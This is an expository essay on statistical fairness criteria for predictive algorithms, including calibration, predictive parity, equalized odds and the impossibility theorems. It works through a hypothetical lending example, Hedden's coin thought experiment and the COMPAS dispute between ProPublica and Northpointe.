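The teacher in the grading example is not quite even-handed. Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but As are correct 18 times out of 20 in Section 1 and only 6 times out of 10 in Section 2. Long's argument still holds in the lending example, where each score means the same thing in both groups. Every Green repayer whom the lender refuses has a low score, and the lender would also refuse a Blue applicant with that score.

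Someone behind the veil of ignorance who knows they would repay, but doesn't know their score, would prefer to be Blue because Blue repayers are more likely to have high scores. Long instead holds the score fixed and changes only the group. The disagreement is about which comparison matters for fairness, and we can't settle it with arithmetic.

Long holds the score fixed because the decision-maker does not know the outcome. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip know that 150 people are short enough to go, but they have only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of exclusion, and it would be wrong to give the men a higher chance than the women. Equal false positive rates require this equal chance, which makes sense here because the organizers know who qualifies. A lender doesn't know who will repay, so it can equalize repayers' chances of rejection across groups only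 by treating people with the same apparent risk differently.

Long also argues that equalizing error rates can require the wrong correction. Suppose a government gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, and Black defendants have a higher rearrest rate than white defendants. With a single cutoff, Black defendants who would not be rearrested are more likely to get the money than white defendants who would not be. Equalizing these rates would mean setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants or a lower one for white defendants. A defender of equal error rates could answer that an unneeded payment harms nobody, so the rate to equalize is the share of people who would be rearrested but get no money. But a single cutoff usually misses a smaller share of these people in the higher-risk group, so equalizing that rate would move the cutoffs in the same direction.

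Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If many people in a community are jailed unnecessarily, each further mistaken detention may do more damage, which would justify a higher cutoff for its members. Long thinks the harm done by errors should determine the cutoff. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, has a similar concern but keeps a constraint on errors. A wrongful refusal hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, so Ramnarayan weights refusals by their effect and equalizes the expected harm. If a refusal did twice as much harm to Green repayers as to Blue ones, Green's false negative rate would have to be half of Blue's.

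### Who pays for poor predictions

Hardt and colleagues defend their definitions by arguing that they shift the burden of uncertainty to the lender, which can collect better data. With one cutoff, much of that burden falls on people who would repay but have low scores, and they can do little about it. A lender that simply maximizes profit may not bother learning to predict a small group well. Equalized odds gives the lender more reason to do so, because one poorly predicted group, however small, limits the rates it can use for everyone.

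This is a serious reply to the case for a single cutoff, which treats people with the same score as equally risky. The score reflects only what the lender has measured. Of Green's 800 low scorers, 160 would repay, and better data might identify some of them. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that their measure requires each person's true probability, which is often unknown.

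Other defenders appeal to equal concern for each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about them. That ratio is 120 to 80 in Blue and 40 to 160 in Green. But under the lender's single cutoff, it equals the ratio of high scorers to low scorers, so infra-marginality affects this test as well. Lazar and Stone instead object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group when its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The lender passes this test if it is judged by overall accuracy, which is 80% in both groups.

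Corbett-Davies and colleagues dispute the argument from incentives. In the Broward County data, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the risk estimates ranked the reoffender higher 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. Yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, so the gap did not come from worse predictions. Making the predictions for Black defendants worse could even close it. The false positive rates became equal when the ranking of Black defendants was right only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Checking false positive rates alone would not reveal this, but equalized odds usually would, because the worse predictions also miss more of the people who reoffend.

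Equal opportunity can also harm applicants. When the lender achieves it by refusing 250 high-scoring Blue applicants, it loses profit, and 200 people who would have repaid don't get loans.

The lending example can also test the incentive itself. Suppose a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, and the lender could buy data showing exactly which Green applicants will repay. With no fairness requirement, the data would be worth 200 repaid loans. Under equal opportunity they would be worth 304, so the incentive is stronger, as Hardt and colleagues predict. Under equalized odds they would be worth only 153, because the lender's best policy would be to match Blue's false positive rate of 27.3% by lending to about 185 Green applicants it knows will default. Equalized odds does strengthen the incentive to improve predictions for both groups at once, since perfect data on everyone would be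 worth 585 repaid loans, compared with 400 without a requirement.

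## Predictions that mean the same in every group

A loan officer must decide on an application before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. The officer has only a score or a recommendation and needs to know how far to trust it. Predictive parity and calibration within groups therefore compare outcomes across groups among people who received the same decision or score, whereas equalized odds compares the decisions given to people with the same outcome.

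Predictive parity holds when the positive predictive value is the same in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = Blue) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = Green)

The lender in the example satisfies it, since 80% of the people it approves would repay in either group. Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of decisions. For every score s and every group a, it requires that

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

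The lender's scores meet this condition too, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the true repayment rates of high and low scorers in both groups.

A weaker version requires only that people with the same score have the same repayment rate in every group, whatever that rate is. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines calibration this way, and only this version can apply to COMPAS, whose scores are not probabilities. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a score of 0.8 for reoffending. If only 20% of people with that score reoffend in each group, the weaker version holds and the stronger one fails. Some philosophers think the stronger version just adds a demand for accuracy, while others think overstating everyone's risk is itself unfair.

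### When a calibrated score fails predictive parity

Suppose the lender switches to a score with three values, each accurate in both groups. The applicants are the same, so 560 Blue and 320 Green would still repay.

| Score | Blue applicants | Would repay | Green applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 80 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 160 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 760 | 152 |

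If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.6, 480 of its 600 Blue borrowers repay, or 80%, but only 168 of its 240 Green borrowers do, or 70%. The rates differ even though every score means the same thing in both groups, because most approved Blue applicants have a 0.9 and most approved Green applicants have a 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.9, the gap disappears because everyone the lender approves has the same score. The original two-score lender satisfied predictive parity for the same reason.

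COMPAS shows the same pattern. In data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Chouldechova found that the scores were roughly calibrated by race. They also satisfied predictive parity when "high-risk" meant a score above four or any higher cutoff. But at the lowest cutoff, where everyone counts as high-risk, the positive predictive value equals the base rate, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

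The objection to equal error rates therefore also applies to predictive parity, which can fail under a single cutoff and hold under two different ones. To bring Green's figure up to 80%, the lender could approve only 40 of the 160 Green applicants who score 0.6, while still approving all 200 Blue applicants with that score. An auditor who checked only positive predictive values would find nothing wrong. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that calibration has the same weakness when a tool reports only "low" or "high" risk. With two labels, the weaker version of calibration requires only that each label have the same predictive value in every group, which a tool can achieve by using different cutoffs for different groups.

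### The case for calibration

The usual argument for calibration within groups is that without it, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose applicants with a score of 0.8 repaid 80% of the time in Blue but only 60% of the time in Green, and the lender needed a 70% chance of repayment to break even. The lender would do best to approve the Blue applicants with that score and refuse the Green ones.

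The COMPAS scores had this defect because they overstated women's risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that some judges mentally discount women's scores, but their evidence is only anecdotal.

The scores in that example were roughly calibrated by race but clearly not by sex, so it is unclear whether a seven meant the same thing for a Black woman and a white man. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within a few chosen groups cannot answer such questions, because each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's invented example, a score of 8 goes with an 80% chance of the outcome among Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but the chance is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex, and 70% if we use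 all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating on many more groups would reduce it, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because the people about whom a predictor is wrong are themselves a group.

Hu refutes the claim that racial calibration determines what each person's score means. This does not refute the argument from incentives, and even extends it, because a judge who sees that a score is too high for women has a reason to adjust it whether or not it is calibrated by race. Hu also allows that calibration may be a useful diagnostic, since a failure of calibration shows that group membership carries information the score omits.

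### Redlining with calibrated scores

Leaving out most of the relevant information can also make a score calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, so it scores people only by zip code. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race. If Black applicants mostly live where default rates are high, the bank can still refuse nearly all of them.

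To see how much this hides, suppose the 2,000 applicants in the lending example live in two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside, and the lender ignores their original scores.

| | Blue applicants | Green applicants | Original high scorers | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 900 | 100 | 65% of each group | 59% of each group |
| Riverside | 100 | 900 | 15% of each group | 29% of each group |

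The lender gives everyone in Hillside a score of 0.59 and everyone in Riverside a score of 0.29. Each score equals the repayment rate among both the Blue and the Green applicants who receive it. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender's cutoff is 0.5, so it approves everyone in Hillside and refuses everyone in Riverside. It therefore approves 90% of Blue applicants and 10% of Green applicants.

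The lender refuses 135 Green applicants who had high scores under the old system, 108 of whom would have repaid. A high scorer's chance of getting a loan is now 97.5% in Blue and 32.5% in Green. Yet the lender never looks at anyone's group, its scores are calibrated, and it satisfies predictive parity, because 59% of its borrowers in each group repay.

The policy also cuts the lender's profit by more than 60%, because 590 of its loans are repaid and 410 are not, compared with 640 and 160 under the original policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore classify such a lender with those who sacrifice profit to avoid dealing with a group. They add that the same thing can happen through inexperience, when a model's designers leave out important predictors.

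Any group's scores can be blurred in this way. If the lender gave every Blue applicant a score of 0.56 and every Green applicant 0.32, the scores would be calibrated, but with a 50% cutoff the lender would approve everyone in Blue and no one in Green. Blurring can also favor a group. If a court tool gave every white defendant the average risk for white defendants, and that average fell below the cutoff for detention, none of them would be jailed.

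A designer usually doesn't have to work for calibration, either. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings, ordinary training without a fairness constraint produces scores that are calibrated in the weaker sense. An organisation that reports calibrated scores may therefore have done nothing more than fit its model well to the features it chose.

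### Hedden's coins

Calibration is not enough for fairness, but it could be necessary. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that it is the only common statistical criterion that might be necessary.

Hedden imagines that each person receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into Room A or Room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden then picks an assignment of coins and people, and supposes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

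| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The argument has three premises. The first is that fairness does not require a criterion if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it. The second is that reading the labels is perfectly fair, since it ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each coin, and predicts better than any alternative could. The third is that reading the labels violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including statistical parity, predictive parity and both halves of equalized odds. It follows that fairness requires none of the ten. The violations arise because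 most of the coins in Room A are easy to predict and all of those in Room B are close to even, not because of base rates, which are equal.

Calibration still holds because the scores are the true chances. Hedden also gives the usual argument for calibration, that without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups, but says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness.

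Hedden's conclusion is only about whether predictions are unfair to people because of their group. Hedden accepts that a fair prediction can contribute to an unjust decision, but thinks the remedy is often to change something other than the algorithm. For example, if a congestion charge falls hardest on poor drivers, a city can keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Where no such remedy is available, Hedden agrees that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm.

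### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's conclusion about the coins but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. We can measure a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but we cannot release a defendant a thousand times and count the new offences, so the developers of COMPAS used data on thousands of other defendants.

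Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. An insurer might set a driver's premium using only that driver's own record, or using the records of other people of the same age. In the second case, the driver pays for what strangers did. They argue that this is wrong unless something outweighs it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. To be justified, such a prediction may have to meet further conditions, such as spreading the harm of mistakes proportionately across groups, and equalized odds might be the way to do that.

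Critics of this principle, such as Schauer, reply that judging people by their own records also relies on generalizations. Viganò and colleagues answer that tossing one coin a thousand times is different from tossing a thousand coins once. Their argument leaves open the possibility that fairness requires equalized odds, but gives no independent reason to think so, and they do not claim to know which criterion would make group-based predictions fair.

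Hedden's second version of the case causes them more trouble. Real borrowers are assigned at random to two rooms, and a perfectly calibrated algorithm, which could have been trained on other people's data, predicts whether they will default. The error rates may still differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how anyone has been treated unfairly because of their room.

A defender of equal error rates can reply that room assignment doesn't matter to anyone. Random sorting would produce exactly the split in Hedden's table about once in 138 billion tries. Smaller differences would be common with 20 people in each room, but they would shrink as the rooms grew. A difference between thousands of Blue and Green applicants therefore has some cause other than luck. Hedden concedes that race, unlike room assignment, influences people's features and behavior, but answers that a single fair case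 that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, reject this way of testing criteria. They agree that the coin predictions are fair, because the difference between the rooms is an innocent statistical artefact, nothing is at stake, and neither room suffers from background injustice. But they think the case starts to look unfair if people play repeatedly for benefits and burdens, and more so if one room is already disadvantaged. Hedden also considers payoffs and sees nothing unfair in them, as long as nobody's treatment depends on their room.

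This dispute is partly about what a fairness criterion is for. Hedden's method can show that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but not that they never matter in a society with a history of discrimination. Lazar and Stone care more about norms that depend on such a context. Their own norm condemns avoidably poor predictions for disadvantaged groups, and it applies to redlining because the lender could avoid them. If it went back to using its original scores instead of neighbourhoods, the share of correct decisions would rise from about 70% to 80% for Green and from about 60% to 80% for Blue.

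*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns, burden some demographic groups more than others and operate amid structural injustice. One still seems morally worse than the other, and the paper argues that neither statistical criteria nor predictive justice can fully explain why.

### Is calibration special?

Other critics object to the role that Hedden leaves for calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

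Hu recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Benjamin Eva. An insurer gives some drivers a risk score of 5%, but the true risk at that score is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones. These old drivers are safer than the young ones but get the same score. At a score of 10%, the error favors old drivers, and the two errors cancel out, so Eva concludes that the insurer treats neither age group more favorably. Hu replies that an old driver with good credit is treated unfairly compared with a young one, and won't be much comforted to hear that the algorithm is fair overall because it is too lenient on old drivers with bad credit. The example is weak against Hedden in particular, because Hedden asks about fairness to individuals, and that driver still has a complaint.

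Eva prefers base rate tracking, which requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. Average scores can then differ between groups only as much as base rates do. Stewart and colleagues prove that calibration in the stronger sense guarantees this. If every score is accurate within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, and the gap is zero. The coin algorithm therefore satisfies base rate tracking as well, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms. Base rate tracking was not on Hedden's list, which is partly why calibration was the only criterion to survive.

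Base rate tracking does rule out some scores that pass the weaker version of calibration. If the lender swapped its two scores, giving 0.2 to the applicants who repay 80% of the time and 0.8 to the others, each score would still correspond to the same repayment rate in both groups. But Blue's average score would be 12 percentage points below its base rate, and Green's would be 36 points above. *Reevaluating COMPAS* proposes four ways to measure how badly COMPAS violates base rate tracking.

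It cannot detect redlining, however, because the neighbourhood scores average 0.56 in Blue and 0.32 in Green, which exactly match the base rates. It could not even detect a random shuffle of the original scores among Green applicants, since the average would stay the same.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in a different way, because both calibration and base rate tracking conflict with equalized odds in all but special cases. Their criterion, Spanning, is compatible with equalized odds in more cases. It requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. In their reply to Eva, they acknowledge, as Eva emphasizes, that Spanning constrains scores within each group. This constraint is very loose. A lender could give 999 Green applicants a score of 0.1 and the last one a score of 0.9, and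 Green's base rate of 32% would still lie between them.

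## Why the group criteria cannot all hold together

So far, whenever the lender has met one group criterion, it has violated another, and a cleverer policy would not avoid this. Several researchers proved in 2016, during a public argument about COMPAS, that most of these criteria contradict each other when base rates differ between groups.

### The COMPAS dispute

In this dispute, "positive" means high risk. A false positive is someone labelled high-risk who is not arrested again, and a false negative is someone labelled low-risk who is arrested again.

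In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that the tool made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate but in very different ways. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of everyone Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the people scored before trial, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. Arrests are an imperfect record of who reoffended. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, also by ProPublica, treats a score of five or more as high-risk and gives the counts in the first four rows below.

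| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| High-risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low-risk.

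Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalyzed the data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that a high-risk label is about equally reliable for both races. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

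That September, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool as calibrated. They found that Black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of rearrest. In the "high" category, 75% of Black and 73% of white defendants were rearrested. The gap was wider in the "low" category, at 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants.

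Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. If only scores of eight or more count as high-risk, the false positive rates drop to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But this helps COMPAS less than they suggest, because the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9 while the ratio between the rates grows from about two to almost three. They also complained that Northpointe designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, but that objection applies as much to the county's practice as to ProPublica's study.

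ProPublica stood by its findings and argued that the tool looks very different to a wrongly labelled defendant than to a judge. It added that COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants high-risk although 51% were rearrested, and 35% of white defendants although 39% were. Accurate scores can produce such gaps, so the gaps do not show that the COMPAS scores were wrong. The lender in the example has accurate scores for both groups, yet it approves 60% of Blue applicants when 56% would repay and 20% of Green applicants when 32% would.

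The same reply states that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those percentages are shares of the defendants who were not rearrested. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, the label was wrong for 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, so using the wrong denominator reverses the comparison.

Chouldechova reanalyzed the 6,150 people in the table and found that both sides' figures were correct. The gap in false positive rates persisted among people with few prior offences who faced only a misdemeanor charge, so longer criminal records do not fully explain it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge. If each high-risk label added a year to the person's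 sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 78 days more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

ProPublica made an error that neither side noticed at the time. It dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this and puts the overall rate of rearrest at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction changes the predictive values but barely changes the error rates ProPublica relied on.

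### Chouldechova's identity

The reason both sides could be right is a piece of bookkeeping. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the pN people who have the outcome, the classifier catches a share 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. By the definition of positive predictive value (PPV), each of these correct labels comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones on average. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

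FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the lending example, where a positive is again a repayer, Blue's false positive rate should be 1.273 × 0.25 × 0.857 = 27.3%, and Green's should be 0.471 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9%. Both match the rates calculated from the counts.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), which is the odds of having the outcome. The false positive rates must then differ in the same proportion as the odds. For the COMPAS defendants the odds are 1.06 and 0.65, a ratio of 1.63. No adjustment to the tool can change that ratio, but its designers can choose where the difference appears. Suppose they keep the rates for white defendants as they are and match two of the three for Black defendants:

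| Matched for both races | Left unequal | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false positive rate | False negative rate | 68% | 48% |
| PPV and false negative rate | False positive rate | 38% | 23% |
| Both error rates | PPV | 70% | 59% |

The top row would mean calling more than two-thirds of Black reoffenders low-risk, compared with 28% now. Chouldechova thinks letting the predictive values differ may be best in at least some cases, and notes that a designer can do this by setting a different cutoff for each group.

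When base rates differ, the identity allows the criteria to hold together only if no positive label is ever wrong. This exception is often described as perfect prediction, but the predictor can still miss positives. Suppose a lender could identify half of the repayers in each group with certainty and approved only them. In both groups, it would have a predictive value of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 50%. It would satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds while rejecting 440 people who would have repaid.

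### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their result concerns calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions. The average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not. The balance conditions correspond to equal true and false positive rates for a decision-maker who reports probabilities and not just labels.

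The first step of the proof is that, under calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will repay. If 600 people have a score of 0.8, their scores add up to 480, and calibration means that 480 of them will repay. The same holds at every other score, and so for the group as a whole. The total is 600 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2 = 560 in Blue and 200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.2 = 320 in Green.

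Now let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. Blue has 560 repayers and 440 defaulters, and Green has 320 and 680, so

Blue: 560y + 440x = 560

Green: 320y + 680x = 320

Each equation is a straight line, and any calibrated score puts each group on its own line. The lender's scores put Blue at y = 0.714 and x = 0.364, and Green at y = 0.5 and x = 0.235. The balance conditions require both groups to be at the same point. But the lines cross only at y = 1 and x = 0, where every repayer has a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0.

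For any base rate p, the line is py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

whenever y is less than 1. If two groups share the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal too. The three conditions can therefore hold together only with perfect prediction or equal base rates.

Equal base rates make it possible for all the conditions to hold, but don't guarantee it. Hedden's two rooms of coins have equal base rates and calibrated scores, yet the coins that land heads have an average score of about 0.69 in one room and 0.52 in the other. Giving everyone the common base rate as their score always satisfies the conditions, but doesn't distinguish between people. Whether a more informative score can also satisfy them depends on the data. If people with identical features must get identical scores, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete,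 so no known method is fast in every case.

The proof applies however the scores were produced, whether by a judge's hunches or by software, and whether or not the scorer looks at race. It does require calibration in the strong sense, because only then do the scores add up to the number of repayers. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so Chouldechova's identity, rather than this proof, applies to them directly.

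### Statistical parity against equalized odds

Statistical parity has a similar conflict with equalized odds. If both groups have true positive rate T and false positive rate F, a group with base rate p has an approval rate of pT + (1 − p)F. The difference between the two groups' approval rates is then

(difference in base rates) × (T − F)

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if T = F, meaning that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan. A lottery or approving everyone satisfies both definitions, but no policy that favors repayers can. At the lender's best point under equalized odds, the formula gives 0.24 × (0.564 − 0.179), or about 9 percentage points, which is the gap between approving 395 people in Blue and 303 in Green.

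Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about scores, although they overlook the exception for a constant score. They also show that statistical parity, defined as equal average scores, is incompatible with calibration, because a calibrated score's average is the group's base rate. However, decisions can satisfy both statistical parity and predictive parity. If the lender approved 200 high scorers from each group, both groups would have an approval rate of 20% and a predictive value of 80%, but repayers would have a 29% chance of a loan in Blue and a 50% chance in Green.

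### The same conflict in aptitude testing

Psychologists had this argument about aptitude tests decades earlier. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if a common line relating scores to later performance consistently gave predictions that were too low for the group's members. Cleary compared the test scores and grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At one college, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, and at the other two, the lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. Flores and colleagues applied the same idea when they checked whether one curve related COMPAS scores to rearrest for both races, and they cited the professional standards for educational and psychological testing in support.

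Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that Cleary's definition was one of several that could not all be right. He expressed each definition as the correlation that a fair test would have with group membership. In the lending example, the correlation between group and outcome, r(AY), is 0.24, and the correlation between score and outcome, r(SY), is 0.59.

| What should not depend on group | Required correlation of score with group | In the lending example |
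|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, among people with the same score (Cleary) | r(AY) ÷ r(SY) | 0.41 |
| The gap between outcomes and scores, both in standard units | r(AY) | 0.24 |
| Scores, among people with the same outcome | r(AY) × r(SY) | 0.14 |
| Scores | 0 | 0 |

The lender's scores have a correlation of 0.41 with group, so they pass Cleary's test and fail the others. Cleary's condition is related to calibration, the third row is related to equalized odds, and the last is statistical parity. All four agree if group and outcome are uncorrelated, which here means equal base rates. The first three also agree if the score predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Darlington's versions constrain only correlations, so the later theorems go beyond his result, but his versions already showed the structure of the conflict.

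### Keeping calibration and one error rate

One response to the theorems is to keep calibration and require only one equality between the groups' error rates, such as equal average scores for repayers or an equal weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *On Fairness and Calibration*, and prove that adding a second, different equality again requires perfect prediction.

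Pleiss and colleagues' method makes the better-predicted group's scores less accurate by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and the group's errors rise until they match the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues also prove that no method can do better with the same information.

The lender could equalize the sum of two errors across the groups by giving some Blue applicants, chosen at random, a score of 0.56 whatever their real score. The errors are the amount by which repayers' average score falls short of 1 and the average score of defaulters. They add up to 0.65 in Blue and 0.74 in Green, so the lender would have to rescore about 245 Blue applicants. About 147 of them would be high scorers. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the cutoff for a loan is a score of 0.67, so all 147 would lose their loans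 and no one in Green would gain one.

The lender cannot equalize even one of the two errors on its own. Green repayers have an average score of 0.5, but Blue repayers would average 0.56 even if everyone in Blue got the same uninformative score of 0.56. The problem is reversed for defaulters, who average 0.364 in Blue but cannot average more than 0.32 in Green. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS, where matching the false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same number.

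They had more success on other data. On a heart-disease dataset, equalizing a weighted cost between middle-aged and older adults required little change. On income data, they equalized one error rate between men and women but widened the gap in the other rate. They conclude that it may often be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) avoids the random withholding by giving each group its own information budget, a less arbitrary way to achieve calibration and one equal error rate.

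### Separating the score from the decision

The theorems also allow a score to be calibrated while the decisions made with it have equal error rates. The lender achieves both at its best point under equalized odds, where its scores stay calibrated but it no longer applies the same cutoff to everyone.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a decision-maker can reach such decisions by applying one cutoff to everyone, for some calibrated score, exactly when two conditions hold in every group. The share of approved people who repay must be at least the cutoff, and the share of refused people who default must be more than one minus the cutoff.

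The lender meets both conditions if its cutoff is 0.5. In Blue, 80% of approved applicants and 40% of refused applicants would repay. In Green, the figures are 60% and 20%. So the lender could score approved applicants 0.8 in Blue and 0.6 in Green, and refused applicants 0.4 in Blue and 0.2 in Green. Each score would be accurate, everyone above 0.5 would get a loan, and the error rates would be equal.

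This does not violate either theorem, because the predictive values and the average scores still differ between groups. But the lender would achieve it by hiding what it knows. The Blue applicants with a score of 0.4 would include about 205 people whose real chance of repaying is 0.8. Calibrated redlining uses the same trick for a different purpose, and the trick would stop working as soon as someone looked at the original scores.

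### Tolerating small gaps

Nobody expects two rates to match to the last decimal, so it matters whether the conflict survives a little slack. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it does, in a sense. Suppose each of their three conditions holds to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

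f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

This guarantee weakens quickly as the tolerance grows. With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, so the base rates must be within 0.105 of each other or the prediction must be very good. With a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32. The lender's base rates differ by 0.24, so the theorem doesn't restrict the lender at that tolerance.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) listed combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value for two groups, in steps of one percentage point, and counted those that satisfied Chouldechova's identity. Across all the pairs of base rates they tried, the total rose from 3,640 with no tolerance for differences between the groups to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points on each rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than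 20 points apart.

They then searched five real datasets for a set of people whom a classifier could select while keeping all three gaps small. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, they found one at every selection size they tried. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, they found none.

The search used the true outcomes to choose people, so it shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that anyone could learn to make it from the available features. Bell and colleagues argue that one could always write a model that picks the chosen set, but a model that memorizes a list of names is useless for the next applicant.

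Small tolerances are also easiest to meet when few people are selected, because error rates near zero cannot be far apart. Suppose the lender allows gaps of 5 points and lends only to high scorers. It can then make at most about 195 loans in Blue and 130 in Green, compared with 800 under its usual policy. A tutoring program with a fixed number of places, the kind of case Bell and colleagues have in mind, would lose nothing by this. A lender would refuse more than half of its good applicants to keep the two groups' error rates similar.

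### Belief and action

The conflicting criteria may address different questions. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system like COMPAS might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman developed a more precise version of this idea in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing in each group, so it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant. Because fairness usually concerns how people are treated, a measure of belief is poorly suited to assessing it.

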